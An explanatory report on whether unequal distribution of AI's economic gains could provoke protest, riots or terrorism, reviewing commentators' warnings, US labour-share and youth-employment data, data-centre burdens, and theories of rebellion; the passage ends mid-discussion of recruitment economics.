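# Uneven distribution of AI gains and the risk of political violence

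## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Artificial intelligence (AI) brings money to the people who own it, to those who supply its chips and buildings, and to many who use it well at work. It also threatens the pay of people whose work it can do. Writers on AI have worried since at least 2019 about the political consequences if few people gain and many lose. A common fear is violence, including riots, attacks on machines and companies, terrorism, and even civil war. Social scientists were studying whether inequality causes such violence long before anyone asked the question about AI. "AI gains" covers income, wealth, jobs, cheaper services and political influence, whether people, firms or countries obtain them.

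### Who makes the claim

Adrian Wooldridge, the global business columnist at Bloomberg Opinion, makes one of the most forceful versions of the claim. In an August 2026 column, Wooldridge wrote that AI could become "the greatest grievance-producing machine the world has seen", because it upsets established ways of working, makes a few people exceedingly rich and takes away everyone else's sense of control. Wooldridge warned that this kind of resentment "can explode into terrorism". The evidence offered is two historical parallels and two alleged attacks. The parallels are with the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, and the American populists of the late nineteenth century. The alleged attacks both took place in April 2026, one on AI executives and one on a city councillor who had backed a data centre. Wooldridge also cites Yannick Veilleux-Lepage of the Royal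 Military College of Canada, who warns that anti-AI groups could copy the violence of earlier militant environmental and animal-rights groups.

Others make similar claims. The risk consultancy RANE predicted in September 2025 that "at least some of the aggrieved will resort to violence", and listed among their motives seeing owners make vast profits amid mass joblessness. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) describes "anti-AI radicals" who could organise against AI entrepreneurs and the people who depend on AI if redistribution or protected jobs fail to arrive. Timothy Heath, a defence researcher at RAND, makes the strongest claim in Small Wars Journal's *Could Artificial General Intelligence Adoption Start a Civil War in America?* (2025). He argues that AI able to match human professionals could put large numbers of lawyers, analysts and programmers out of work, that some of them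 would lead an already discontented public against the state, and that the state's attempt to crush them could start a civil war.

The strongest form of the claim is that if a few owners capture most of the AI gains while many other people lose income, standing or control over their lives, and governments do not share out the gains, some of those left out will attack machines, companies and people. It also holds that they will do so more often than they would if equally capable AI had come with more evenly shared gains. These writers tend to leave out this comparison, but it is the most important part of the claim. Without it, a single attacker is enough to make RANE's "at least some" true, and no evidence could count against the warning.

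The idea has appeared before in research on AI risk, usually in a sentence or two. *Global AI Ethics* (Hagerty and Rubinov, 2019) connects social inequality to civil unrest and violent conflict by citing "troubling links" in other scholars' work. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI firms promise in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits, partly for the sake of stability, because people who keep their standard of living "may be less likely to initiate a destabilizing response". Several of the studies it cites at that point deal with unemployment and economic conditions, and the mechanism it describes is a cushion against personal loss, which has little to do with how rich anyone else becomes.

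*Fairness in AI and Its Long-Term Implications on Society* (Bohdal, Hospedales and colleagues, 2023) spells out more of the steps. In its account, biased systems for hiring, lending and sentencing marginalize a group, whose members protest. Institutions that have come to depend on the systems cannot easily remove them, some protesters escalate to violence, and other strains, especially climate change, could turn the unrest into civil war. But this account begins with discrimination and treats income only as one of the things discrimination affects. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024), a classification of AI risks, repeats a warning by Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, that AI could stoke social tensions if politicians do not intervene. All four papers present unrest as a reason to care about some other subject, and they rely on citations for the step from inequality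 to violence.

Some people who expect great inequality do not expect an uprising. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, describe monopoly, falling wages and highly concentrated ownership, and fear that this arrangement will last. A powerful group could use AI surveillance to find and suppress its opponents, which would mean extreme inequality with very little visible disorder. Carlos Felipe Balcazar, in *AI taking your job isn't the only problem, it's dividing workers too*, doubts there will be a mass uprising because AI helps some workers and harms others, making them unlikely to form a united front.

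### Protest, riot and terrorism

Much public comment does not specify what kind of trouble the speaker has in mind. *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Gates expects a period of "social, political, and economic upheaval", which could describe a change of government as well as a riot. Semafor's *Pick your poison in the AI apocalypse* describes the AI race as "pouring gasoline on social unrest". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said that the pitchforks had already arrived, but he was referring to the elections of 2026 and 2028, according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026). The same article quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warning that concentrated wealth could "break society".

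At least three separate claims hide in such language:

- Unequal AI gains lead to more peaceful protest.
- Unequal AI gains lead to more riots.
- Unequal AI gains lead to more terrorism.

Claims about protests, riots and terrorism need different evidence. Protests are frequent, so researchers can count them by town and month. Riots are rarer and come in clusters, so researchers need to compare places that suffered an economic shock with similar places that did not. Terrorism is so rare in most countries that a test needs decades of records from many of them, and researchers must also establish why each attacker acted. Proving one of these claims does not prove the others. Uneven gains could even increase protest while reducing terrorism, since a protest movement that wins concessions may weaken would-be attackers' case for violence.

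Political violence means deliberate harm, or the threat of it, to people or property for a political end. Luddite machine-breaking and a threat meant to change a councillor's vote both qualify. ACLED, an organisation that records political violence and demonstrations worldwide, uses a somewhat narrower definition, the use of force by a group with a political purpose or distinct political effects. It distinguishes protests from riots by what the demonstrators do. A march against a data centre is a protest if the marchers harm nobody, even if the police attack them, but it becomes a riot if the marchers start smashing windows. ACLED divides riots into violent demonstrations, which it counts under "demonstrations", and mob violence, which it counts under "political violence", so its political-violence total omits many riots. Unrest means collective disorder, which includes both kinds of riot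 but not peaceful protest.

Terrorism is violence by a non-state actor meant to frighten or coerce an audience beyond its direct victims. START, the University of Maryland centre that maintains the Global Terrorism Database, uses a similar definition for the database's early records. They cover illegal force, or threats of it, by people acting outside any government who use fear or coercion to pursue an aim, whether political, economic, religious or social. Attacking one company's office to scare other companies out of the business would count. A dismissed worker who wrecks a former employer's machine out of private spite, with no audience in mind, commits a crime but not terrorism, and perhaps not political violence either.

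### Unequal, poorer, or resentful

People often use "inequality" to mean any of three conditions that might drive people to violence: having less than others, having less than before, or feeling cheated. A person can feel cheated with or without either of the other two.

Vertical inequality is the spread of income or wealth between individuals or households. Its usual measure is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. CORE Econ's *Unit 5 The rules of the game*, a textbook chapter, gives a version that works for very small populations, which is the average income gap between all pairs of people divided by twice the mean income.

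In a hypothetical economy, five people earn 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 thousand dollars a year. The gaps between the ten possible pairs of incomes add up to 200 and average 20, and the mean income is 40. The Gini is the average gap divided by twice the mean income, which gives 20/80, or 0.25. Now the richest person buys an AI system that adds 100 thousand dollars to the economy's yearly income, and keeps all of it. The incomes become 20, 30, 40, 50 and 160. The gaps now add up to 600 and average 60, and the mean income is also 60, so the Gini is 60/120, or 0.50. The Gini has doubled, although the other four people earn the same as before.

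| What happens | Incomes (thousand dollars) | Mean | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | 40 | 0.25 |
| One person receives all the new income | 20, 30, 40, 50, 160 | 60 | 0.50 |
| The five split the new income equally | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 | 60 | 0.17 |
| The owner takes the new income and 30 of the middle earner's pay | 20, 30, 10, 50, 190 | 60 | 0.65 |
| Everyone's income halves, with no new income | 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 | 20 | 0.25 |

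The last row is the mirror image of the second: everybody is poorer and the Gini has not moved. As Our World in Data's *Measuring inequality* (2023) explains, the coefficient measures gaps relative to the mean, so it carries no information about hardship. (The second row also assumes steady prices. If the owner's spending drives up rents, the other four are worse off on the same pay; if AI makes services cheaper, they are better off.)

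The rival explanations of violence make opposite predictions about the second and last rows. If people rebel when their own living standards fall, as the reasoning in *The Windfall Clause* implies, the risk of violence should be low in the second row and high in the last. The reverse should hold if people rebel when they see others pulling ahead. Most warnings about AI describe the fourth row, in which one person loses a living while another gets rich, and there the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

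The Gini responds more to changes around the middle of the distribution than at the extremes. Our World in Data shows that a modest change in it can accompany a much larger proportional change in the share of the richest 1%, so a study that relies on the Gini could miss the concentration that worries people about AI. The Gini also depends on whether income is counted before or after taxes and benefits. CORE Econ puts the Netherlands' Gini in 2020 at 0.40 before them and 0.31 after.

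Horizontal inequality is the gap between groups, such as ethnic communities or regions, and the Gini does not measure it. The five people in the earlier example start with incomes of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60. If those on 20, 40 and 60 live in the north and those on 30 and 50 in the south, both regions average 40. If the three lowest earners live in the north and the two highest in the south, the averages are 30 and 55. The Gini is 0.25 in both cases, but a northern politician could tell voters that the south is living off them only in the second.

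Smith, Pettigrew and colleagues, who reviewed 210 studies of relative deprivation, define it as the judgment that one is worse off than some standard, together with anger and resentment. The standard may not be the one an outsider would expect. Samuel Stouffer's research on American soldiers in the 1940s found that military police, who were promoted slowly, were happier with their prospects than airmen, who were promoted quickly. Stouffer thought this was because the police compared themselves with other military police and hardly ever met an airman. By the same logic, a laid-off translator might resent a former colleague who kept a job more than she resents a billionaire in another state. Smith and colleagues undertook their review because results in the field were "often weak and inconsistent", so a wide income gap may not produce relative deprivation, and relative deprivation may not lead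 to action.

### Seven links

Between a rich AI company and an act of violence against it lie several steps, any of which can fail:

1. The gains are in fact unequal.
2. People perceive that they are.
3. People think the inequality unjust, and not the fair reward of risk or talent.
4. They blame AI or its owners, and not immigrants, the government, foreign competitors or themselves.
5. Other remedies, such as voting, striking, suing or finding another job, look closed.
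6. A few of the aggrieved turn to violence.
7. Those few choose targets connected with AI.

A chain of seven steps can be unlikely even if each step is plausible. If each step had an 80% chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, the whole chain would hold about one time in five. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody knows the real odds.

The fifth link looks weak in the United States now. Wooldridge reports that local opponents blocked or stalled 48 data-centre projects, worth $156 billion in total, in 2025. People who can stop a data centre by attending a planning meeting have an obvious alternative to attacking it. Newsom, too, is referring to votes when he talks about pitchforks.

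The seventh link complicates any count of incidents. If AI put thousands of people out of work and some of them rioted outside a hostel for migrants, the link between AI gains and unrest would be real, but a list of attacks on AI companies would omit the riot. The opposite mistake, counting attacks that have nothing to do with inequality, is easier to make. RANE expects violence over data centres' use of water and electricity, surveillance, fatal accidents, conspiracy theories and the fear that AI will escape human control. A person who attacks a data centre for one of those reasons may never have thought about how the profits are divided. Such an attack is evidence of anger at AI, but it supports the claim about inequality only if inequality was part of the attacker's motive.

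### The base-rate problem

The sixth link is from grievance to violence. Even a grievance that greatly raises the risk of violence can leave that risk tiny for any one person who holds it. Wooldridge cites a poll in which 40% of Americans feared losing their job to technology. The United States has roughly 260 million adults, so that is about 100 million people. Suppose, for illustration, that ten people in the country commit an attack over AI in a given year, and that this fear makes a person twenty times as likely to be one of them. About nine of the ten attackers would come from the worried 100 million, but the chance that any particular worried person commits an attack that year would still be about one in 11 million.

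Better information about individuals helps less than one might hope. A test that caught 99% of future attackers and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would, if applied to those 100 million people, flag about nine attackers and a million people who would never hurt anyone. Reasoning backwards from a known attacker fails for a related reason. Police may find that a suspect feared losing a job to AI, but four in ten Americans have the same fear.

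This doesn't rule out an effect on the country as a whole. With the same made-up risks, halving the number of worried people to 50 million would lower the expected number of attacks from ten a year to between five and six. A government would care about that difference but would struggle to detect it, because chance alone would often move a yearly count this small by about three in either direction.

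## Economic data on who has gained and lost from AI so far

By late 2026 there are plenty of figures, most of them American, on who has gained and lost from AI, but they describe an economy that is changing for many other reasons too. How unequal the gains are also depends on which groups one compares: owners with workers, some workers with others, towns that host data centres with everyone who uses them, or rich countries with poor ones.

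### Owners and workers

The labour share is the part of business income that goes to workers as pay and benefits. Most of the rest goes to owners. In the United States, the labour share fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, cites official estimates that corporate profits grew 9% in the same quarter, or by $400.9 billion at an annual rate.

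Most of the fall in the US labour share came too early for AI to have caused it. The share was 63.9% at the start of 2000, and a chart in Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, shows it mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010. So roughly seven of the eleven percentage points lost since 2000 were already gone about a decade before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says in Roytburg (2026), *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, that the economy's surprising productivity gains so far also predate AI.

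Pay can rise while the labour share falls. Output per hour rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. If hourly pay had risen 1% over the same year, after adjusting for the same prices, workers would have been better off, but a labour share of 53.7% would have fallen to 53.1% because output grew faster than pay. That would be expected to cause trouble only if workers resented others pulling ahead.

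AI's effect on owners is easier to see in the accounts of particular companies. The chipmaker Nvidia made a net profit of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in a single quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Anthropic, which sells AI models, took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, but still made an operating loss, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Much of the wealth in companies like Anthropic therefore depends on the expectation of later profits, but shareholders can often use it now by selling shares or borrowing against them. Because the richest tenth of American households own most shares, a rise in AI share prices can widen the gap in wealth years before the companies make a profit.

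Babina and colleagues found that American companies that invested more in AI grew faster in sales, employment and market value, but that the gains went mainly to larger firms (cited in Marciniak, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*). Small business owners may therefore have as much reason as employees to feel left behind.

### Workers and other workers

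The best-known evidence of harm to workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a Stanford Digital Economy Lab paper by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). It uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million American workers. The paper follows one set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. It scores each occupation by how much of the work a large language model could take on or speed up, sorts the occupations into five groups from least to most exposed, and compares people of the same age across the groups.

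Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (89 workers rather than 110 for every 100 at the start). Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025) put the gap at 13%, a figure that still circulates. Comparing it with the new figure exaggerates how fast the gap has grown, because the 13% was adjusted for shocks to individual firms. Without that adjustment, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and 19% in June 2026.

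Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and even the most exposed group of occupations grew by about 4%, so this is far from mass unemployment. Firms have been hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them faster. Base pay has hardly diverged, although the records leave out bonuses and shares. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task outright, while employment has held steady or grown where they mostly use it as an aid.

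A shortage of openings is an unusual grievance because the people it affects can't be sure what caused it. A graduate who sends out 200 applications and hears nothing back can only guess why, whereas a worker whom a firm replaces with software knows the date, the employer and probably the reason.

The three economists do not claim that AI caused the gap. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and when the economists compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the difference between the most and least exposed fifths halves, from 18 percentage points to 9. Perhaps something else hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be best at what colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, the most exposed young workers lost about 13 points relative to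 the least exposed in the ADP sample, but only about 2 in the government's American Community Survey, which is small enough to be chance.

Iscenko and Millet (2026) point to interest rates as an alternative explanation for the decline, since rates began rising in March 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates and got almost the same result, though they concede that their measure suits goods industries better than office work. The end of the pandemic boom in exposed jobs explains only part of the decline, because the boom had already ended by November 2022 and the gap kept widening for more than three years afterward.

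In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) looked for the same pattern in two public data sets and partly found it. They compared how young workers fared in exposed jobs and in other jobs, then subtracted the same comparison for older workers. By this measure, young workers had lost about 16% in employer records up to the end of 2025 and about 12% in a household survey running to September 2026, but the survey figure shrank to 2% when Meng and Chen gave small and large groups of workers equal weight. Their historical comparison makes it harder to blame AI, because young workers in the same industries had relative losses of 15% to 18% around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, before generative AI was available. However, employment of older workers in exposed industries fell in both earlier downturns and seems not to have fallen this time.

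Studies of firms that adopt AI have conflicting results too. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) cites Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum's finding that American adopters cut early-career hiring by 22% from 2023. Meng and Chen cite a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard that found no such effect.

Fairlie and Wu's *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026) uses American survey data from June to August 2026, when many new graduates enter the job market. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump relative to earlier summers, and did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when those who wanted a job but had stopped looking were counted. This can be consistent with the Stanford data, because a graduate who trained as a programmer but now works in a shop is missing from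 an exposed occupation in that data and counts as employed in Fairlie and Wu's. The unemployment rate does not capture what that graduate has lost.

Job advertisements show a similar pattern. Figures from the jobs site Indeed, cited in *The Capability Transfer* (2026), show that entry-level postings in May 2026 were down 7.5% on a year earlier, while senior postings were up 14.7%. People with at least ten years' experience made up 30% of applicants for entry-level jobs, so beginners face more competition for fewer openings. Overall, occupations exposed to AI in the United States have probably become harder for young people to enter, though it is unclear how much of this is due to AI.

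Within a single job, AI tends to help the least skilled workers most. Marciniak describes an experiment by Noy and Zhang in which 453 professionals did writing tasks, some of them with ChatGPT. Those who used it took 40% less time and produced work that graders rated 18% better, and people who had started out worse improved more. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that an AI assistant helped 5,172 customer-support agents solve 15% more problems per hour, with the largest gains for novices. These results measure performance, which employers may or may not reward with higher pay. If an assistant brings novices up to the level of veterans, a firm could raise the novices' pay or stop paying veterans extra. Either would narrow the pay gap, but veterans would resent the second.

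Freelancers have no employer to soften AI's effects on their work. Four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on one online platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The report also cites research in which demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24% while demand for writing and translation fell sharply. Marciniak cites Hui, Reshef and Zhou, who found that freelancers with strong records also lost work, and that some of the best may have lost the most.

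Lost earnings also understate the harm of losing a job. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. A fifth of workers said they would keep their job even if offered a guaranteed income worth 120% of their pay. That share was about the same among low and high earners.

### Places

A chatbot's users may live anywhere, but its electricity and water come from somewhere in particular. Data centres took 5% of Ireland's electricity in 2015 and 22% in 2024, Marciniak reports, and contracts already signed could bring their share to 31% by 2034. In Virginia, which hosts more of them than anywhere else, the figure is as high as 26%, according to The Soufan Center's *As Data Centers Proliferate, Anti-AI Resistance Has the Potential to Turn Violent* (2025). (Data centres also run email, films and online shops, so AI accounts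 for only part of this.)

The evidence that data centres raise their neighbours' electricity bills is less clear than the public argument suggests. Virginia's legislative audit commission found that data centres were covering the full cost of supplying them, so households were not subsidising them at the time. But higher electricity prices and the new power stations and lines needed for future demand could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's costs at the state's main utility. Bloomberg reported that wholesale electricity prices rose 267% over five years in the worst-affected places. The Soufan Center cites this figure as a rise in consumer rates near data centres, but wholesale power is only part of a household bill.

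Data centres can also burden nearby communities in ways that don't appear on a bill, by competing for electricity and water. From 2022, builders in parts of West London, where data centres cluster along a motorway, learned that some new housing might have to wait until 2037 for an electricity connection. Population growth and electric heating and transport had also strained the grid, but connections were first come, first served, so large users could take the remaining capacity. Near Santiago, Google planned a data centre in a region where drought was a concern. A Chilean environmental court partly annulled the approval in February 2024 and required an assessment of how climate change would affect the local aquifer. Google then withdrew the design and said a new one would use air cooling.

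In return, a host community gets construction work, tax revenue and a small number of permanent jobs. The Soufan Center notes that companies often build where land is cheap and counties offer tax breaks to attract employment, and that a finished data centre needs few staff. How much a county gains therefore depends heavily on the tax deal. Full property tax on a building full of expensive computers can bring in a lot of money without adding pupils to local schools, but a county that waived the tax to win jobs may be left with the noise and the power lines. Hosts can bargain over other terms too. Ireland, for example, now requires new data centres to provide generation or storage to match their demand, as well as extra renewable power.

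### Countries

Profits from AI go mostly to the countries that own AI companies, rather than to those that host data centres or use the products. Marciniak writes that advanced chips, cloud computing and AI investment are concentrated in a few countries, which gives those countries and their companies power over everyone else's access. Cheaper models, and models that anyone can download, have reduced that power. A university in a poor country can now run a capable system without an American company's permission, but it still has to buy or rent the chips, and it earns no share of the profits.

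Most of the evidence on jobs comes from a few rich countries, so it offers little guidance about other countries. A country that earns some of its income from customer support, translation or routine programming for foreign clients could lose money even if no local firm adopts AI. The drop in freelance writing and translation work on online platforms suggests how this might happen, since clients and freelancers there often live in different countries.

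### Cheap services and thin profits

Income statistics mostly miss AI's most widespread benefit. More than a billion people use AI, many without paying. Free help with a legal letter or a medical question doesn't raise the user's income, so it doesn't change the Gini coefficient or the labour share, but it may be worth a great deal to someone who could never have afforded a lawyer.

The price of AI has also dropped steeply. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The newest models cost much more, so people who can pay still get better AI than people who cannot, but capabilities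 that only the rich can afford this year may be nearly free in two years.

Most companies that buy AI have gained little profit from it so far. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before. Competition may be forcing companies to pass the gains on to customers, which would make a concentration of AI gains less likely. Or most companies may not yet have worked out how to use AI well, which would only delay that concentration.

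Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in a November speech that competition could turn AI into "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity", according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). Alternatively, he said, a handful of winning companies could keep the gains while the labour share continues to fall. He did not predict which would happen, saying that "No one knows the degree to which the benefits will be shared."

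### Measured, forecast and visible

The record-low labour share, Nvidia's profits, the missing entry-level jobs and the electricity that data centres use are all measurements, though AI's part in the low labour share and the missing jobs is in doubt. Mass displacement is still a forecast, and some forecasts have already been wrong. Fairlie and Wu quote Larry Fink, the head of the investment firm BlackRock, who worried that 2026's graduates could face the highest unemployment in years, but their data for that summer do not show this. They also note that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had expected more displacement by now. Virginia's higher household bills are also a forecast, and much of the value of AI companies that do not yet make money is based on forecasts.

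CBS News' *This number helps explain why many Americans are down on the economy* links the public's gloom to the labour share, but people don't see the labour share directly. They see pay that lags behind prices, job applications that get no reply, power bills, windowless data centres at the edge of town and news reports about billionaires. They are less likely to notice a 13-fold fall in the price of something they already got for free. The Soufan Center suggests that AI's perceived effect on employment may matter more as a cause of violence than its actual effect. If so, a rise in electricity bills that people wrongly blame on AI could provoke them more than a real loss of entry-level jobs to AI that they blame on a bad economy.

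## Theories of why inequality should, or should not, lead to violence

The best-known theories of rebellion start from the idea that people act on what they believe has happened to them. The theories differ on which kind of disappointment leads to violence. Critics reply that disappointment is far more common than rebellion, so something else must determine whether people rebel. Applied to AI, the theories lead to different guesses about who will turn violent, when and against whom, and events could prove some of them wrong.

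### Disappointed expectations

Relative deprivation entered the study of rebellion mainly through Ted Robert Gurr's book *Why Men Rebel* (1970). *Why Men Rebel Redux* (Gurr 2011) repeats the book's definition of it as a perceived gap between the goods and conditions of life people think they are entitled to and those they think they can get and keep. The gap can open because people's prospects fall or because their expectations rise. A translator whose clients switch to software still expects a professional's income but can no longer earn it. An office worker on steady pay who hears for years that AI will make everyone rich may come to expect more, and feel cheated without having lost anything.

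Gurr never thought that a gap between what people believe they deserve and what they think they can get was enough to cause political violence. People must also believe that political action is justified and might work, and they need enough organisation to stand up to a government that can repress them or channel their anger elsewhere. Forty years later, he still defended the core of the argument but called it incomplete. He regretted having treated violent reactions to injustice as irrational, and he gave group identity more weight. He also noted that protesters against globalisation were mainly young people in rich countries who benefited from it. If anger at AI follows that pattern, some of its most active opponents will be people whom AI has made better off, and a study of only displaced workers would miss them. Tests of the theory also need care because in 1970 Gurr used "political violence"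 as shorthand for a range of events that included peaceful demonstrations.

James C. Davies argued that people revolt when a long improvement in their circumstances ends in a short, sharp reversal, because their expectations keep rising after their circumstances have worsened. His theory, the J-curve, combines ideas from Marx and Tocqueville. As Davies read them, Marx expected revolution when workers' misery deepened relative to their employers' wealth, while Tocqueville thought it followed reforms that raised hopes the regime could not meet. Programmers could fit the curve well, since their pay and prospects rose for decades and a collapse in demand for their work would leave them with expectations formed in the boom. If Davies was right, unrest over AI should begin among people who were doing well until recently, and soon after their setback.

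The J-curve did badly when tested on the 1960s riots in Black neighbourhoods of American cities, which Davies had offered as support for it. He had measured Black Americans' economic satisfaction by dividing their average family income by their average years of schooling, then comparing the result with the same ratio for the whole population. Miller, Bolce and Halligan (1977), in *The J-Curve Theory and the Black Urban Riots*, pointed out that this index turned down in the 1950s, about a decade too early. When they rebuilt it from individuals' survey answers from 1956 to 1968, they found no J-curve. In four of the seven survey years, Black respondents appeared to get slightly more income per year of schooling than white respondents, because people with little schooling tend to earn more for each year of it. The index did not measure frustration, and neither does the labour share, so the labour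 share's record low cannot show by itself that American workers feel cheated.

In 1966 the British sociologist Walter Runciman argued that people feel deprived of something only when they lack it, know of others who have it, want it, and think they could realistically have it. Few people ever expected to own a chip company, so they may resent Nvidia's profits less than the lack of a junior job they had expected to get. Runciman also distinguished egoistic deprivation, in which a person is worse off than others in her own group, from fraternal deprivation, in which her whole group is worse off than another. A translator who thinks her employer should have kept her instead of a colleague feels egoistic deprivation. If translators as a group think AI companies are profiting at their expense, they share a complaint and can organise around it. This distinction is consistent with Balcazar's doubt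 about a mass uprising, since workers divided by AI should mostly feel egoistic deprivation.

According to relative deprivation theory, people feel worse off when others succeed. In *The Changing Tolerance for Income Inequality in the Course of Economic Development*, Hirschman and Rothschild (1973) argued that other people's success can instead encourage them for a while. They compared this to two lanes of traffic stuck in a tunnel. When the right lane starts to move, drivers in the left lane cheer up because they expect to move soon. If only the right lane keeps moving, they suspect foul play, and some will cross the line between the lanes. Albert Hirschman, who wrote the main text, called the initial good cheer the tunnel effect.

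Hirschman's evidence included a 1961 survey in the favelas of Rio de Janeiro. Nearly half the residents said their own situation had worsened over five years, and another three in ten saw little change. Yet most said industrial growth had benefited people like them, meaning friends, acquaintances or other Brazilians who had found jobs. Stouffer's 1944 survey found American airmen unhappy about promotion, but Hirschman suspected that the rapid promotions around them had raised their spirits earlier in the war.

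Michael Rothschild's mathematical appendix shows how tolerance can run out without any new shock. Suppose owners' income grows at a rate g while workers' income stays flat, and workers' hope of catching up fades at a rate h. If workers feel no envy, their extra contentment after t years is proportional to:

g × t × e^(−ht)

Workers' contentment rises at first because the owners' success keeps growing, and falls once hope fades faster than that success grows. It peaks after 1/h years, where h is the yearly rate at which hope fades, so if hope fades by about a fifth each year, the peak comes after roughly five years. Faster growth makes the rise and fall larger but does not change when the peak comes. If workers are also envious, their contentment peaks sooner and ends up lower than it began. Davies's theory requires a downturn to start a revolt, but in this model the passage of time is enough.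 A government therefore gets no warning, because no particular event occurs when people lose patience.

People's tolerance of inequality depends on whether they can picture themselves among the winners. Hirschman expected little tolerance where the gains go to one ethnic, religious or regional group, or to foreigners, and in most countries the owners of the leading AI companies are foreigners. He also noted that people who think the total to be shared is fixed take a neighbour's advance as a sign that they will soon lose out. AI may provoke that reaction from the start. Dario Amodei has warned that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level jobs in fields such as law and finance within one to five years. A junior employee who hears this and watches a colleague do twice the work with AI has reason to expect dismissal rather than promotion. In that case anger should appear early. If the tunnel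 effect does operate, and people accept others' gains because they expect their own to follow, a country could be calm now and a few years from serious trouble. The absence of riots in 2026 is therefore weak evidence against the claim that inequality leads to violence.

### Why most aggrieved people do nothing

Petersen (1993), in *A Community-Based Theory of Rebellion*, reverses the question in Gurr's title, *Why Men Rebel*. He argues that people have nearly always had reasons to rebel, so the puzzle is why they so seldom do and how anyone finds the courage.

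The free-rider problem is one reason inequality might not lead to violence. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that rational people will not work for a shared benefit they would receive anyway, unless their group is small or someone rewards those who help or punishes those who don't. Gordon Tullock applied the argument to revolution in 1971. Suppose a law sharing out AI profits would be worth $5,000 a year to a laid-off clerk, and joining a riot would raise the chance of its passing by one in a million. Her expected gain from joining is half a cent a year, and she would risk injury, arrest and a criminal record. If the law passes, she gets the money whether or not she joined. Tullock concluded that people who take part are mostly after private rewards, such as loot, excitement or a job under the new regime.

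This calculation deters rioters more than it deters terrorists. A rioter is one of thousands, but someone who attacks a company alone may believe, rightly or wrongly, that the attack will change something. Olson also made an exception for small groups, whose members are more likely to act together. Forty households beside a planned data centre each have a lot at stake and can see who comes to meetings, while unemployed graduates scattered across a country have neither advantage. On Olson's reasoning, action should begin around particular sites long before any general uprising of displaced workers, and most of it should be legal, because a planning objection is far less risky for the objector than arson. Olson and Tullock's reasoning does not easily explain why millions of people vote and march although each one's effect is negligible, and duty and anger evidently motivate people too.

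Sociologists came to doubt grievance theories for a different reason. Protest movements grew in the 1960s while living standards were rising, which was hard to explain if hardship caused protest. John McCarthy and Mayer Zald argued in 1977 that almost any society has enough discontent to supply a movement, and that the scarce resources are money, staff, volunteers' time and powerful allies. Charles Tilly's *From Mobilization to Revolution* (1978) treated organisation as central to collective action. Gurr later conceded that research mostly supports Tilly on this point, but complained that Tilly never carefully analysed how grievances and beliefs affect the way people organise.

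If a lack of organisation is what limits unrest, the size of the gap between AI's winners and losers will be a poor predictor of it. Unrest will occur where unions, residents' associations, environmental groups and online networks take up the cause, and will be low among people who have lost a great deal but belong to no such group. However, a well-funded movement need not be violent, because an organisation with lawyers, donors and a role in negotiations has a lot to lose if its members start damaging property.

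### A bigger prize and cheaper recruits

Someone who joins a gang or a rebellion gives up the wage of an honest job. This opportunity cost falls when wages fall, so poverty should make recruitment easier. Dal Bó and Dal Bó (2008), in *Workers, Warriors, and Criminals*, cite studies in which higher wages kept people out of crime and people in richer households expressed less support for revolt. But wages and the amount available to steal can rise together in a boom and fall together in a slump, so they built a model that includes both.

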